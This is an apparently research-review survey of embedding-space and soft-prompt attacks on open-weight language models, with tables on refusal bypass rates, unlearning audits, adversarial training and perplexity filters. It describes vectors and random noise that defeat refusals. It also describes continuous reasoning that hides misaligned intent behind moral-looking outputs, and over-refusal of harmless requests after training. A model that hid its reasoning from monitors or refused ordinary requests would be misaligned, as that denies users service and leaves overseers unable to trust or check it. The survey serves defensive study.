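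The evidence comes from one small model and three targets. A shorter account of the same work, *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), adds a fourth target (giving wrong answers) but reports no figures for it. Conciseness and Spanish are also unusually easy to name, so the results may not extend to behavior as complicated as the math prompt that Zhang and colleagues studied.

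### What a reader can infer from projected text

Khashabi and colleagues describe a case in which trusting the projection would be dangerous. A company sells a soft prompt that ranks job applicants and shows its customers the nearest words, which harmlessly describe the task. The vectors might still make the model discriminate against a minority group, and customers who try a few examples might not notice. Vectors optimized to defeat safety training could also have harmless nearest words.

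Some developers may want soft prompts to be hard to interpret. In *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024), Pape, Mavali and colleagues used them to hide system prompts, the standing instructions that companies write for their chatbots and often treat as trade secrets. They started from random values and trained the vectors to produce the same replies as the original instructions. In the most successful of three attempts to recover the text, an attacker with full access to the model and the vectors obtained individual words but nothing meaningful. These tests predate the trained translator, which might recover more.

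The projected words are a reasonable clue to what a soft prompt does if they include the task's answer labels and those labels were not among the starting tokens. A reader who doesn't know the starting tokens can't rule out that the words are left over from them. Whether the words look innocent, alarming or nonsensical is no evidence of whether the prompt is safe or harmful.

A reader with access to the model can test the text by using it as an ordinary prompt and comparing the replies with those the soft prompt produces. This is close to one of the faithfulness measures that Patel and colleagues propose. The text is not an adequate description if the replies differ. If they match, it is adequate for the inputs tested, but the test could miss a bias that affects only a few inputs.

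## Optimized vectors given to aligned open-weight models

Someone with a model's weights can train vectors to defeat its refusals, much as Lester and colleagues trained vectors to label movie reviews. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) reported in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that such vectors made Llama-2-7B-Chat begin its reply to every harmful request they tried by agreeing. When such an attack succeeds, the vectors may have only removed the model's refusal to give an answer it could already produce, or they may have supplied the answer themselves.

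### Refusals under optimized vectors

The main study, *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024), added 1, 5 or 20 trained vectors to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. The vectors were trained only to make the model open with an agreeing phrase, such as "Sure, here is a guide", followed by a restatement of the request.

Of the four 7-billion-parameter models tested, only Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna are chat models. The Mistral version was a base model, and LlamaGuard is a guard model. The results for Llama-2 are therefore the most informative about alignment training.

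| Test on Llama-2 | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors trained for each request, one reply | 53.8% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| Vectors trained for each request, any reply | 89.4% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Shared vectors, new requests, final reply | 89.7% | 89.0% | 66.9% |
| Shared vectors, new requests, any reply | 98.5% | 100% | 99.0% |

In the "any reply" rows, a request counts as a success if at least one of about 20 replies, taken at different points in the search, was not a refusal. For the shared vectors, the researchers trained on 130 requests and tested on the other 390.

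Vectors were not clearly more successful than text-only search when each got a single try. On Llama-2, 20 vectors had a success rate of 68.5 percent, compared with the 56 percent Schwinn and colleagues cite for GCG, a text-only search. On Vicuna, the rates were 93.3 percent for the vectors and 99 percent for GCG. The vector search was about 10,000 times faster. Shared vectors also did slightly better on new requests than fine-tuning Llama-2 to remove its refusals (93.6 against 88.8 percent).

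These rates come from a program that searches for refusal phrases, and it can count successes as failures and failures as successes. Shared vectors trained on all the requests succeeded on 97.7 percent of them with Mistral and failed on the other 12. The paper lists 12 requests that Mistral never fulfilled, and every one contains "illegal" or "legally". The program probably counted agreeing replies as refusals because they repeated those words. One reply published as a success answers a question about killing a neighbor with a guide to committing fraud.

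Nobody checked whether the replies were correct. According to the appendix, the models wrote their replies after the agreeing opening, which suggests that the opening was part of the input. If so, some of the success could be due to the opening. The study has no control that uses the opening without the vectors. A separate classifier detected significantly more toxic language in Llama-2's replies, but not in Vicuna's.

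### Newer models and random noise

*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) compared several attacks on six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers used the 100 requests in JailbreakBench and counted a request as a success if any reply contained at least part of the harmful material. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled the replies, and the researchers read every one it marked unsafe.

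| Model | Plain request | Text search | Optimized vectors | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 44% | 58% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 78% | 95% | 100% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 65% | 75% | 100% |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 77% | 88% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 95% | 70% | 100% |
| Average | 48% | 75% | 81% | 100% |

SmolLM3 and Mistral answered nearly everything without an attack, so the averages understate the effect on safer models. On the other four models, the average rises from 23 percent with plain requests to 66 percent with text search and 79 percent with optimized vectors.

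The most surprising results, in the last column, come from random noise. Dubey and colleagues added random numbers to the embeddings of each request, without optimizing them for that request, and tried again with new numbers until the model gave a harmful reply. This comparison favors noise, since the other methods had only 20 tries. Within 20 tries, noise succeeded on 93 percent of requests to Qwen, slightly less than the optimized vectors, and the hardest request took 160 tries. Some of the requests on which only noise succeeded are also borderline, such as one for a bot that recommends stocks.

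Even so, noise is a useful control because it contains no information about the request. Picking the one success out of 160 random draws adds at most log₂ 160, or about 7 bits, far too little to encode an answer, so the harmful content must have come from the model. The result also suggests refusals can fail under disturbances that leave the request understandable, as Geh and colleagues found with unusual token splits. Past a certain level, adding noise made the replies increasingly nonsensical.

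Someone with the weights can also attack the model in other ways. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and found that jailbreak-tuning, which is fine-tuning that draws on jailbreak prompts, typically did the most damage. Input vectors probably add little to what such a person can already do. They are more interesting as evidence about what alignment training changed, because they leave the weights unchanged.

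### How much information a vector can hold

A prompt of n tokens from a vocabulary of V can carry at most n log₂ V bits. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, that is about 300 bits. A prompt of n vectors, each with d numbers of b bits, can carry

n × d × b = 20 × 4,096 × 16 ≈ 1.3 million bits

This is more than 4,000 times as much, or about 160 kilobytes of text. In principle, the vectors could contain a complete answer that the model merely copies out.

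Models can use only part of this capacity, but that is enough to store a long text in one vector. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a separate vector for each text to make a model reproduce it. With a single vector, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens from books with at least 99 percent accuracy. It did equally well on fan fiction published after its release, so it was not simply recalling its training data. For random words, the limit was 792 tokens.

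Kuratov and colleagues estimated that one vector supplied about 4,900 bits to the model, or 7 percent of the vector's theoretical capacity of 65,536 bits. That estimate is still 16 times the maximum for 20 text tokens. On two smaller models, capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors.

If vectors can make a model write hundreds of random words, using them to make it write one harmful sentence proves almost nothing about its alignment. But vectors can only supply information that was available to the search that produced them. In Schwinn and colleagues' refusal tests, the target contained an agreeing opening and no instructions, so the vectors could have supplied the agreement but probably not the rest of the answer. The vectors also worked on new requests that the search had never used, which supports this.

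### Facts that a model was supposed to forget

The two explanations are harder to separate in tests of unlearning, further training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model. Schwinn and colleagues wrote 55 questions for the version of Llama-2 trained to forget Harry Potter, which Cherepanova and Zou had tested with gibberish. The original Llama-2 answered 34.5 percent correctly, and the unlearned version answered 3.6 percent. With shared vectors, the unlearned version answered 30.9 percent correctly at least once during the search, counting answers decoded from its intermediate layers, and 25.5 percent counting only its normal output.

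The evidence suggests that the knowledge was still in the model. The training targets did not contain the answers, yet vectors trained on a quarter of the questions recovered 28.6 percent of the answers to the rest. Using more vectors made the results worse, although it would have given the search more room to store answers.

However, the vectors may not have been necessary. When the researchers sampled 100 varied replies to each question without any vectors, the unlearned model gave the right answer at least once for 27.8 percent of the questions. Comparing 100 tries with the original model's single try is also misleading, since the original would presumably have done better with 100 tries too.

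Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, argue that optimized vectors are too powerful to test whether a model has unlearned something. They used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and trained vectors to make models write the exact answers. Llama-2 needed an average of 3.07 vectors if it had never seen the material, 2.95 if it had been fine-tuned on it, and 3.06 to 3.40 after unlearning, depending on which of seven methods was used. None of these differences was statistically significant. The variation between questions was larger than the averages, so the test could have missed a modest difference.

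The model that had never seen TOFU is the important control. It could not have known facts about invented people, so the vectors must have supplied them. Chen and colleagues also found single vectors that made a model write 150 random characters, and sets of ten that made it write over 400. With 94 possible characters, a random string of 150 contains about 980 bits.

These findings conflict with Schwinn and colleagues' less than they seem to, because only Chen and colleagues included the answers in the training targets. Chen and colleagues' study confirms that vectors can supply a fact used in the search, as Cherepanova and Zou's gibberish may have done, but it does not show that Schwinn and colleagues' vectors contained facts about Harry Potter. Schwinn and colleagues' TOFU results are weaker evidence, because the team did not test a model that had never seen the material. Overlap with the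 correct answers rose from below 0.3 to about 0.5, but some of that increase could come from scoring many replies per question.

Even text prompts may be able to give a model answers. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined a test in which a 100-token optimized prompt raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55 percent on about 1,300 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Storing that many correct answers would take about 1,430 bits, and the prompt could hold about 1,500.

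This calculation shows only that the prompt had enough room for the answers. The search had used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to most of the answers. To test whether they could get into the prompt anyway, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorized them, then optimized a prompt on that copy using seven of the questions. The prompt raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. It may have carried over some of the answers, but it may also have made the model better at multiple-choice questions in general. Testing a prompt optimized on a copy that had not memorized the test would help distinguish these possibilities.

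Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers disclose an "injection budget", an estimate of how much information an attack could add. They also recommend testing in more than one format. In their test of an unlearned model, an optimized prompt produced 53.9 percent accuracy when the model picked a letter but 26.3 percent when it wrote out the answer.

### Soft prompt size as a measure of distance

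Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, treats the number of vectors as a measurement. The idea is that a model needs only a few vectors to show a behavior it can already nearly produce, and many for one that is far from its usual behavior. For a model M, a set of examples D and a required loss T, the distance is

C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T }

where L(M, D, n) is the loss with n trained vectors. None of the tasks had an obvious threshold, so Nordby mainly looked for the point at which adding vectors stopped helping.

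The experiments used small Pythia models. In the pathfinding task, the model received a small grid with obstacles and had to write the moves from one square to another, or report that no path existed. In the chess task, it had to predict the moves in games between human players. The table gives the loss on examples not used in training.

| Vectors | Pathfinding, 410 million parameters | Chess, 160 million parameters |
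|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.69 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 0.54 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 0.59 | 1.01 |
| 256 | not tested | 0.94 |
| 1,024 | not tested | 0.91 |

Pathfinding improved little after four vectors and not at all after 16, while chess kept improving into the hundreds of vectors. Even with 1,024 vectors, the chess model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests it had no real chess ability and the vectors combined various other abilities to imitate the look of a game record. By contrast, a single vector made the same model repeat one token fairly reliably.

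A low loss can therefore reflect the format of the answers as well as skill. The pathfinding model with one vector did only slightly better than guessing evenly among four directions, which would give a loss of 1.39. Training stopped early for most tasks, which may be why 64 vectors did worse than 16 on pathfinding.

Kuratov and colleagues showed that one vector can store a long text, so we learn little about the model from the number of vectors needed for a single fixed reply. The number is more informative for Nordby's vectors, which had to work on a large variety of new grids and games that they could not have stored. But in these two tasks, a small network generated each vector from extra information, such as the chess players' ratings, so the number of vectors understates how much the training could adjust.

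Nordby used the same method to try to undo the chat training of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, training the vectors only to improve prediction of ordinary web text. Without vectors, the chat model's loss on such text was 0.025 higher than the base model's. With 64 vectors for each model, the difference fell to 0.009. The chat model still tended to write dialogues, but in the sample outputs it complied much more readily with questionable requests. The training data had not been chosen to include harmful replies, so the vectors probably weakened the chat training rather than training the model to produce such replies. This evidence consists of a few examples from one small model.

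### Images and continuous reasoning

Users of a service that accepts only text can't enter vectors. Schwinn and colleagues noted in 2023 that vectors trained on one model also don't transfer directly to another, because each model has its own embedding space. But in normal operation, some models process vectors that match no token.

Models that accept images use a separate network to convert each picture into vectors, which enter the language model alongside the embeddings of any text. A user controls only the pixels, but even a 224-by-224 color image contains about 1.2 million bits. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that altered images could break the alignment of such models when the text attacks of the time mostly failed, according to a paper by Schwinn and colleagues from the same year. Searching for such an image with gradients requires the model's weights, but anyone can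 upload the finished picture. These experiments predate current models, so they can't establish how vulnerable those are.

A text-only monitor would miss whatever the image adds, but it could still check the user's words and the model's reply. In the vector attacks by Schwinn and colleagues and by Dubey and colleagues, the harmful request remained in plain English. Checking for odd-looking replies would be less useful, because Schwinn and colleagues found that replies under attack had lower perplexity than normal ones. Repetition may explain part of this, since they reported in an earlier paper that attacked models sometimes repeated the same phrase.

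Most reasoning models write intermediate steps as text, but a continuous thought model feeds its internal state, a vector, back in as the next input without first choosing a token. This is more efficient, but it removes the readable record of the reasoning, as *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) points out. A user can't set these vectors directly, so they are mainly a problem for monitoring.

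*Ulterior Motives* (2026) used questions about social situations to test whether a model's continuous reasoning can be misaligned while its outputs look moral. In one condition, the reasoning was misaligned but more than 91 percent of the outputs were moral, so a monitor that read only the outputs would have found little wrong. Linear probes could detect the misaligned reasoning, even though the researchers had trained them on cases where aligned and misaligned reasoning led to different outputs. The signal was strongest in the early reasoning steps. The study covers only one type of continuous thought model, and the probes require access to the model's internal states, which a transcript does not provide.

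## Safety training on perturbed embeddings

Optimized embedding vectors, and even random noise, can make an open-weight model answer requests it normally refuses. Alignment training uses ordinary text, so one possible remedy is to train the model on altered vectors too. In embedding-space adversarial training, a program changes the vectors of a harmful request until the model is likely to comply, then trains the model to refuse the changed version. Researchers mainly hope this will also protect models against text attacks, which take much longer to find.

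### The inner and outer steps

Most later studies build on the method that Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. Each training example consists of a harmful request, a harmful reply and a refusal. The inner step looks for small changes δ to the request's embeddings e that make the harmful reply as likely as possible:

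δ* = argmax log p(harmful reply | e + δ), where ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε for each token i

The limit ε is the radius. The outer step then changes the model's weights to minimize

log p(harmful reply | e + δ*) − log p(refusal | e + δ*) − log p(good reply | ordinary prompt)

The first term makes the harmful reply less likely, and the second makes the refusal more likely. The third keeps the model useful, because without it the model could minimize the other two by refusing everything. The program repeats both steps throughout training, so the perturbations target the current version of the model. Researchers call this a min-max objective because the outer step minimizes the same probability that the inner step maximizes.

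Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius at 5 to 10 percent of the average embedding length. A 5 percent shift turns an embedding of average length by less than 3 degrees. Even a change that small can matter, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' math prompt for GPT-OSS.

The method takes little compute because an attack can use the gradient to adjust a vector directly. An earlier method, R2D2, trains models on GCG suffixes, and has to run the model on many candidate token swaps to find each one. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for one R2D2 attack, compared with 10 of each for a vector attack. R2D2's whole training procedure took at least 299 times as much compute as theirs.

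### First results

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and attacked each with 40 harmful requests. They used GCG and two methods that write readable jailbreaks: AutoDAN, which evolves prompts, and PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. All five models became more robust on average. Every attack worked less often on Gemma and Zephyr, but PAIR still succeeded often on Phi-3-Mini and Mistral. A variant of the training that needs no ordinary conversations stopped all the attacks on Phi-3-Mini.

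A GCG suffix adds whole tokens and PAIR replaces the entire request. Neither resembles the small perturbations used in training, so the protection must generalize, plausibly because both kinds of attack move the model's activations away from refusal, as Ball and colleagues found for many GCG suffixes. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma in the same way but without perturbations, it became no more robust, so the perturbations were essential.

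The researchers also report a correlation of 0.99 between Gemma's loss under vector attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that vector attacks could replace text attacks when testing a model. But their p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was calculated from only four versions of the model.

### Perturbing the inner layers

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to activations inside the network. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue that inner layers represent concepts more abstractly, so a perturbation there may trigger a failure even if nobody has found an input that causes it. They acknowledge that some of the resulting activations could never arise from a real input. They aim to prepare the model for unknown problems in ordinary use, not to stop an attacker who can alter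 activations.

Their perturbations were chosen to increase the model's error, not to produce a particular harmful reply. They did not test jailbreaks, but in one experiment they planted eight trojans, which are trigger words that produce a fixed response, in Llama-2-7B-Chat and tried to remove them without using the triggers. Inner-layer training worked better than embedding-space training on one dataset and worse on another, and some settings of both methods made the trojans harder to remove.

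In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models with perturbations chosen to elicit specific harmful replies. They applied the perturbations to four inner layers as well as the embeddings. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B, original | Llama-2-7B, embeddings | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, refusal training only | Llama-3-8B, embeddings and inner layers |
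|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 17.7% | 3.0% | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 27.7% | 4.3% | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2% | 0.7% | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 16.8% | 1.9% | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many harmful examples | 20.8% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training without perturbations produced most of the improvement on Llama-3, although it made PAIR attacks more successful. Comparing the final model only with the original would therefore overstate the effect of the perturbations. The final model was slightly less useful than the original. Its MMLU score fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent, but it still answered 99.8 percent of harmless requests. The researchers also found ways to jailbreak it by hand.

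### Requests in different words

*MIXAT* (2025) reports much less favorable results for embedding-space training. The researchers tried each of 40 harmful requests directly and with six kinds of attack, and counted the attack on a request as successful if any of the seven attempts worked. They had noticed that models trained only on perturbed embeddings were still vulnerable to paraphrases. Their method, MixAT, has a language model rewrite some of the harmful training requests persuasively, then searches for a perturbation around the rewritten version.

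| Model | No defense | Vectors only | Rewritten requests only | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.0% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

On the largest model, training on vectors alone reduced GCG's success rate from 70 to 12.5 percent, but PAIR's only from 97.5 to 65 percent. Training on rewritten requests alone left both rates at 80 percent or more. MixAT, which combines the two methods, reduced GCG's rate to 7.5 percent and PAIR's to 2.5 percent, although its training included neither attack. The combination evidently protects the model better than either method alone, even though the test used so few requests that each one counts for 2.5 percentage points.

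Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) explain the weakness in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* by separating two sources of error. Training may fail to find the worst perturbation around a given request, or it may include too few kinds of request. Existing methods mainly address the first problem, so a model can resist an elaborate attack but still answer the same request in the past tense or another language. To cover more kinds of request, they used a diffusion language model, which can work backward from a harmful reply to prompts likely to produce it. They perturbed 1,600 of these prompts in training and report considerably better robustness than with a fixed set.

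This fits Li and colleagues' finding that refusals learned in English did not carry over to an invented script. Training on small perturbations around English requests may not help with such a script either, but the main evaluations of these methods do not include invented scripts or unusual token splits.

### A theory for a simplified model

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, try to explain why training on vectors protects against text at all. They analyze a single layer of simplified attention that receives N worked examples. Each example is a list of numbers with a label computed by a linear rule, and the model has to predict the label of a new list. Training perturbs the embedded examples by up to ε. The test instead perturbs the original numbers in the last M examples by up to ρ, to imitate an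 adversarial suffix. The test error is then at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σ σ_i⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

The σ_i are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. A larger training radius makes the fraction smaller, so training on perturbed embeddings lowers an upper limit on the damage that changes to the original input can do.

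The proof replaces the training loss with a simpler upper bound and assumes particular starting weights. The inputs are also continuous numbers, so the analysis does not cover swapping one word for another. A smaller upper limit on the error does not guarantee a smaller error.

The formula for the trained model's predictions also suggests that the model is robust partly because, undesirably, it responds less to its input. If the embedding matrix stays fixed, the predictions shrink toward zero as the radius grows. A model that always predicts zero is immune to attack because it ignores its input, like a chatbot that refuses everything.

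Fu and Wang also tested embedding-space training on six language models with 100 harmful requests and six attacks. The table gives success rates for two of the attacks. The last column shows how often a grading model preferred the trained model's answers to an older OpenAI model's answers on ordinary instructions, adjusted for answer length.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|
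| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

These experiments all use the same radius, so they don't test the theory's main prediction. Xhonneux and colleagues had varied the radius on Gemma and found that larger values gave more robustness and less general knowledge, which is consistent with the theory. Fu and Wang also used their analysis to design a training penalty that makes the singular values more even. The penalty raised Vicuna's preference rate from 36.7 to 65.1 percent, though slightly more attacks succeeded, but it lowered Llama-3.1's preference rate from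 45.7 to 29.7 percent.

### Refusing harmless requests

Some of the lost usefulness comes from over-refusal, which standard benchmarks can miss. In the MixAT study, embedding-space training alone lowered Qwen2.5-32B's MMLU score only from 81.1 to 79.7 percent. But on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that tests for over-refusal, the share it answered fell from 98.8 to 42.0 percent. With MixAT, Qwen answered 47.2 percent and Zephyr answered 74.0 percent, compared with about 50 percent for Zephyr after embedding-space training alone. The other two models did worse with MixAT than with embedding-space training alone.

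Xhonneux and colleagues identify one reason for the discrepancy. Multiple-choice tests usually omit the markers that separate a user's message from the reply, and a model may refuse far more often when those markers are present. They also found that models can learn to refuse requests because of their phrasing rather than their content, since most harmful requests in the training data are commands. The version of Zephyr trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please explain to me how to build a bomb?" The researchers saw the same tendency in their own models, though these refused far fewer harmless commands. Refusing based on grammar leads a model to reject harmless commands and answer harmful questions, so more refusals on a test don't necessarily mean a safer model.

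### A negative result on prompt injection

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried embedding-space training against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. They added ten trainable vectors to each planted instruction and adjusted the vectors to make Llama-3.1-8B obey it. They then trained the model to prefer a reply that ignored the instruction. Their six versions of the method differed in where they placed the vectors and how long they adjusted them.

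The table compares these versions with other kinds of training. The fixed injections use six prepared wordings, while the adaptive attacks keep revising the instruction or train another model to write it.

| Training | Fixed injections | Three adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 98.7–100% |
| Fixed text | 1.8% | 84.6–95.1% |
| Text with added vectors, six versions | 2.2–7.0% | not reported |
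| Text found by search | 2.3% | 23.5–31.9% |
| Text found by search, with the SecPO loss | 1.4% | 7.0–12.3% |

All six versions did worse than training on fixed text. A longer search reduced the number of successful injections but also lowered general performance. One of the two best versions scored 25.9 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 46.7 percent after training on fixed text.

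This result is consistent with the earlier ones, partly because the baselines differ. Xhonneux and colleagues compared their models with ones that had no adversarial training. Chen and colleagues' baseline had already been trained on planted instructions similar to those in the test, so adding the vectors had little room to improve it.

The fixed test is also a poor guide to robustness. Training on text found by search scores 2.3 percent on it, slightly worse than training on fixed text, but holds up far better against adaptive attacks. The vector versions might too, but Chen and colleagues did not report results for them against adaptive attacks. Their results show that adding vectors can badly damage a model's skills without helping on familiar attacks, and leave open whether it helps on new ones.

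The threats and perturbations also differ. A model can recognize many harmful requests by their content, but a planted instruction may be a harmless request, such as one for an anagram, that is a problem only because it comes from an untrusted source. Xhonneux and colleagues moved every vector in the request by a small amount, whereas Chen and colleagues added new vectors. Chen and colleagues state no radius, so the only limit they describe is the length of the search.

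Chen and colleagues chose text for their main method partly because real prompt injection attackers supply text. Searching for attack text against an 8-billion-parameter model took 18 hours on 16 data-center GPUs, but they could reuse the results to train a 27-billion-parameter model. This weakens the argument that vectors are necessary to limit computation, at least for prompt injection. Reuse may work less well elsewhere. When the MixAT researchers prepared all their attacks before training Llama-3-8B, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25 to 52.5 percent.

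Other researchers are still developing the vector approach. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) states that generating text attacks during training is often impractical. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a form of inner-layer training that needs fewer computing resources, but tests it only on text classifiers.

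### Robustness beyond the radius

A model that resists perturbations of up to 5 percent of an embedding's length may still fail under larger ones, and someone with the weights can exceed that limit. Soft prompts often move much further, including most of those that Zhang and colleagues studied.

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2026) tested their defense against stronger vector attacks. It trains a model to represent a harmful instruction internally as it would a similar one that it handles safely. The defense blocked more attacks when the attacker could change every number in an embedding than competing defenses did when the attacker could change only one in 32. The attack's strength also depends on the smallest step its search may take, so the result doesn't show how the defense would do against an attacker with no limits.

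A perturbation of unlimited size can turn the embeddings of a harmful request into those of any other text of the same length, including a harmless question. A model that refused under every possible perturbation would refuse that question too. Hu and colleagues set the radius to infinity in training, but they allowed only a fixed number of search steps, which kept the perturbations from reaching every possible input. Training therefore needs some limit on perturbations to keep the model useful, but distance from the original embeddings is only a rough measure of whether an altered input still expresses the same request.

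## Perplexity filters on incoming text

A perplexity filter rejects strange text before the model answers it. Unlike adversarial training, which is meant to make the model itself behave well on strange inputs, it leaves the model unchanged. It suits gibberish attacks, which usually have very high perplexity. The filter takes little compute to run, but it also flags some ordinary prompts and can't detect a harmful request written in normal sentences.

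### Scoring a prompt

The simplest filter rejects a prompt if the perplexity of the whole prompt exceeds a threshold. A small, old model can compute the perplexity; Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2 in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023). The protected model can also score its own input with almost no extra computation, since it already computes next-token probabilities.

No other test is better at detecting pure noise. A string of n tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of V has probability 1/V^n, so

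log [ P(x | language model) / P(x | random tokens) ] = n (log V − log perplexity)

By a standard theorem in statistics, the best way to tell the two sources apart is to set a cutoff on this ratio, which for prompts of equal length is the same as a cutoff on perplexity. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) makes this point about strange strings that developers use to recognize copies of their models. A one-billion-parameter Llama model separated 128 such strings almost perfectly from real chatbot queries. Because of the factor n, high perplexity is weaker evidence when the prompt has only a few tokens.

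A typical attack is a readable request followed by about 20 tokens of gibberish, and the readable part lowers the prompt's average perplexity. A windowed filter therefore splits the prompt into short chunks and rejects it if any chunk has too high a perplexity. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes evaluating each token individually, taking its neighbors into account.

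Checking a prompt in windows also creates more chances for a false alarm. A 200-token prompt divides into 20 windows of ten tokens. If each window of ordinary text independently had a 0.5 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, the filter would flag about 10 percent of ordinary prompts of that length (1 − 0.995^20).

A perplexity filter's results depend heavily on the threshold the developer sets. The developer can score a collection of ordinary prompts and choose a threshold that wrongly flags a fixed share of them, such as 1 percent. This has to be repeated for each scoring model, because perplexities from different language models are not comparable, as *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out.

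### The first tests

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both kinds of filter against GCG suffixes on five open chat models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. They set each threshold at the highest score among AdvBench's harmful requests without suffixes, so that all of those requests would pass. The windowed filter, with ten-token windows, caught every attack. The whole-prompt filter missed about 1 percent of attacks on one model and none on the others.

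Jain and colleagues then ran the filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general helpfulness. On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3 percent of them and the windowed filter flagged 8.9 percent. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5 percent with ChatGLM to 16.2 percent with Guanaco. The researchers say that rejecting about one ordinary prompt in ten is untenable, and suggest sending flagged prompts to other defenses instead.

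The choice of threshold probably explains part of the false-alarm rate. AdvBench's requests are short English commands, and ordinary instructions vary much more. A higher threshold would flag fewer ordinary instructions and might still catch most gibberish.

### Ordinary prompts that look like attacks

Alon and Kamfonas compared GCG attacks with about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven datasets. Nearly 90 percent of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, and all the relevant ones were above 200. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Most of these were single words or short phrases, especially ones with non-English words, mathematics, code, spelling errors or unusual symbols.

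In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is goodd" a perplexity of 1,045. A single typing error would therefore trigger a filter with a threshold of 1,000.

To compare detectors, Alon and Kamfonas used the F2 score,

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The score gives more weight to recall, on the view that missing an attack is worse than rejecting a harmless prompt.

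| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, without human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier using perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The best single perplexity threshold was about 1,000. A threshold of 400 would catch nearly all the gibberish, so its score of 87.0 percent implies that roughly four in ten alarms were false. Adding the prompt's length helped because the attacks were long, while many ordinary prompts with extreme perplexity were very short. The classifier that combined perplexity and length caught 355 of 359 gibberish attacks in the test set, and its scores imply at most a handful of false alarms among about 26,000 ordinary prompts.

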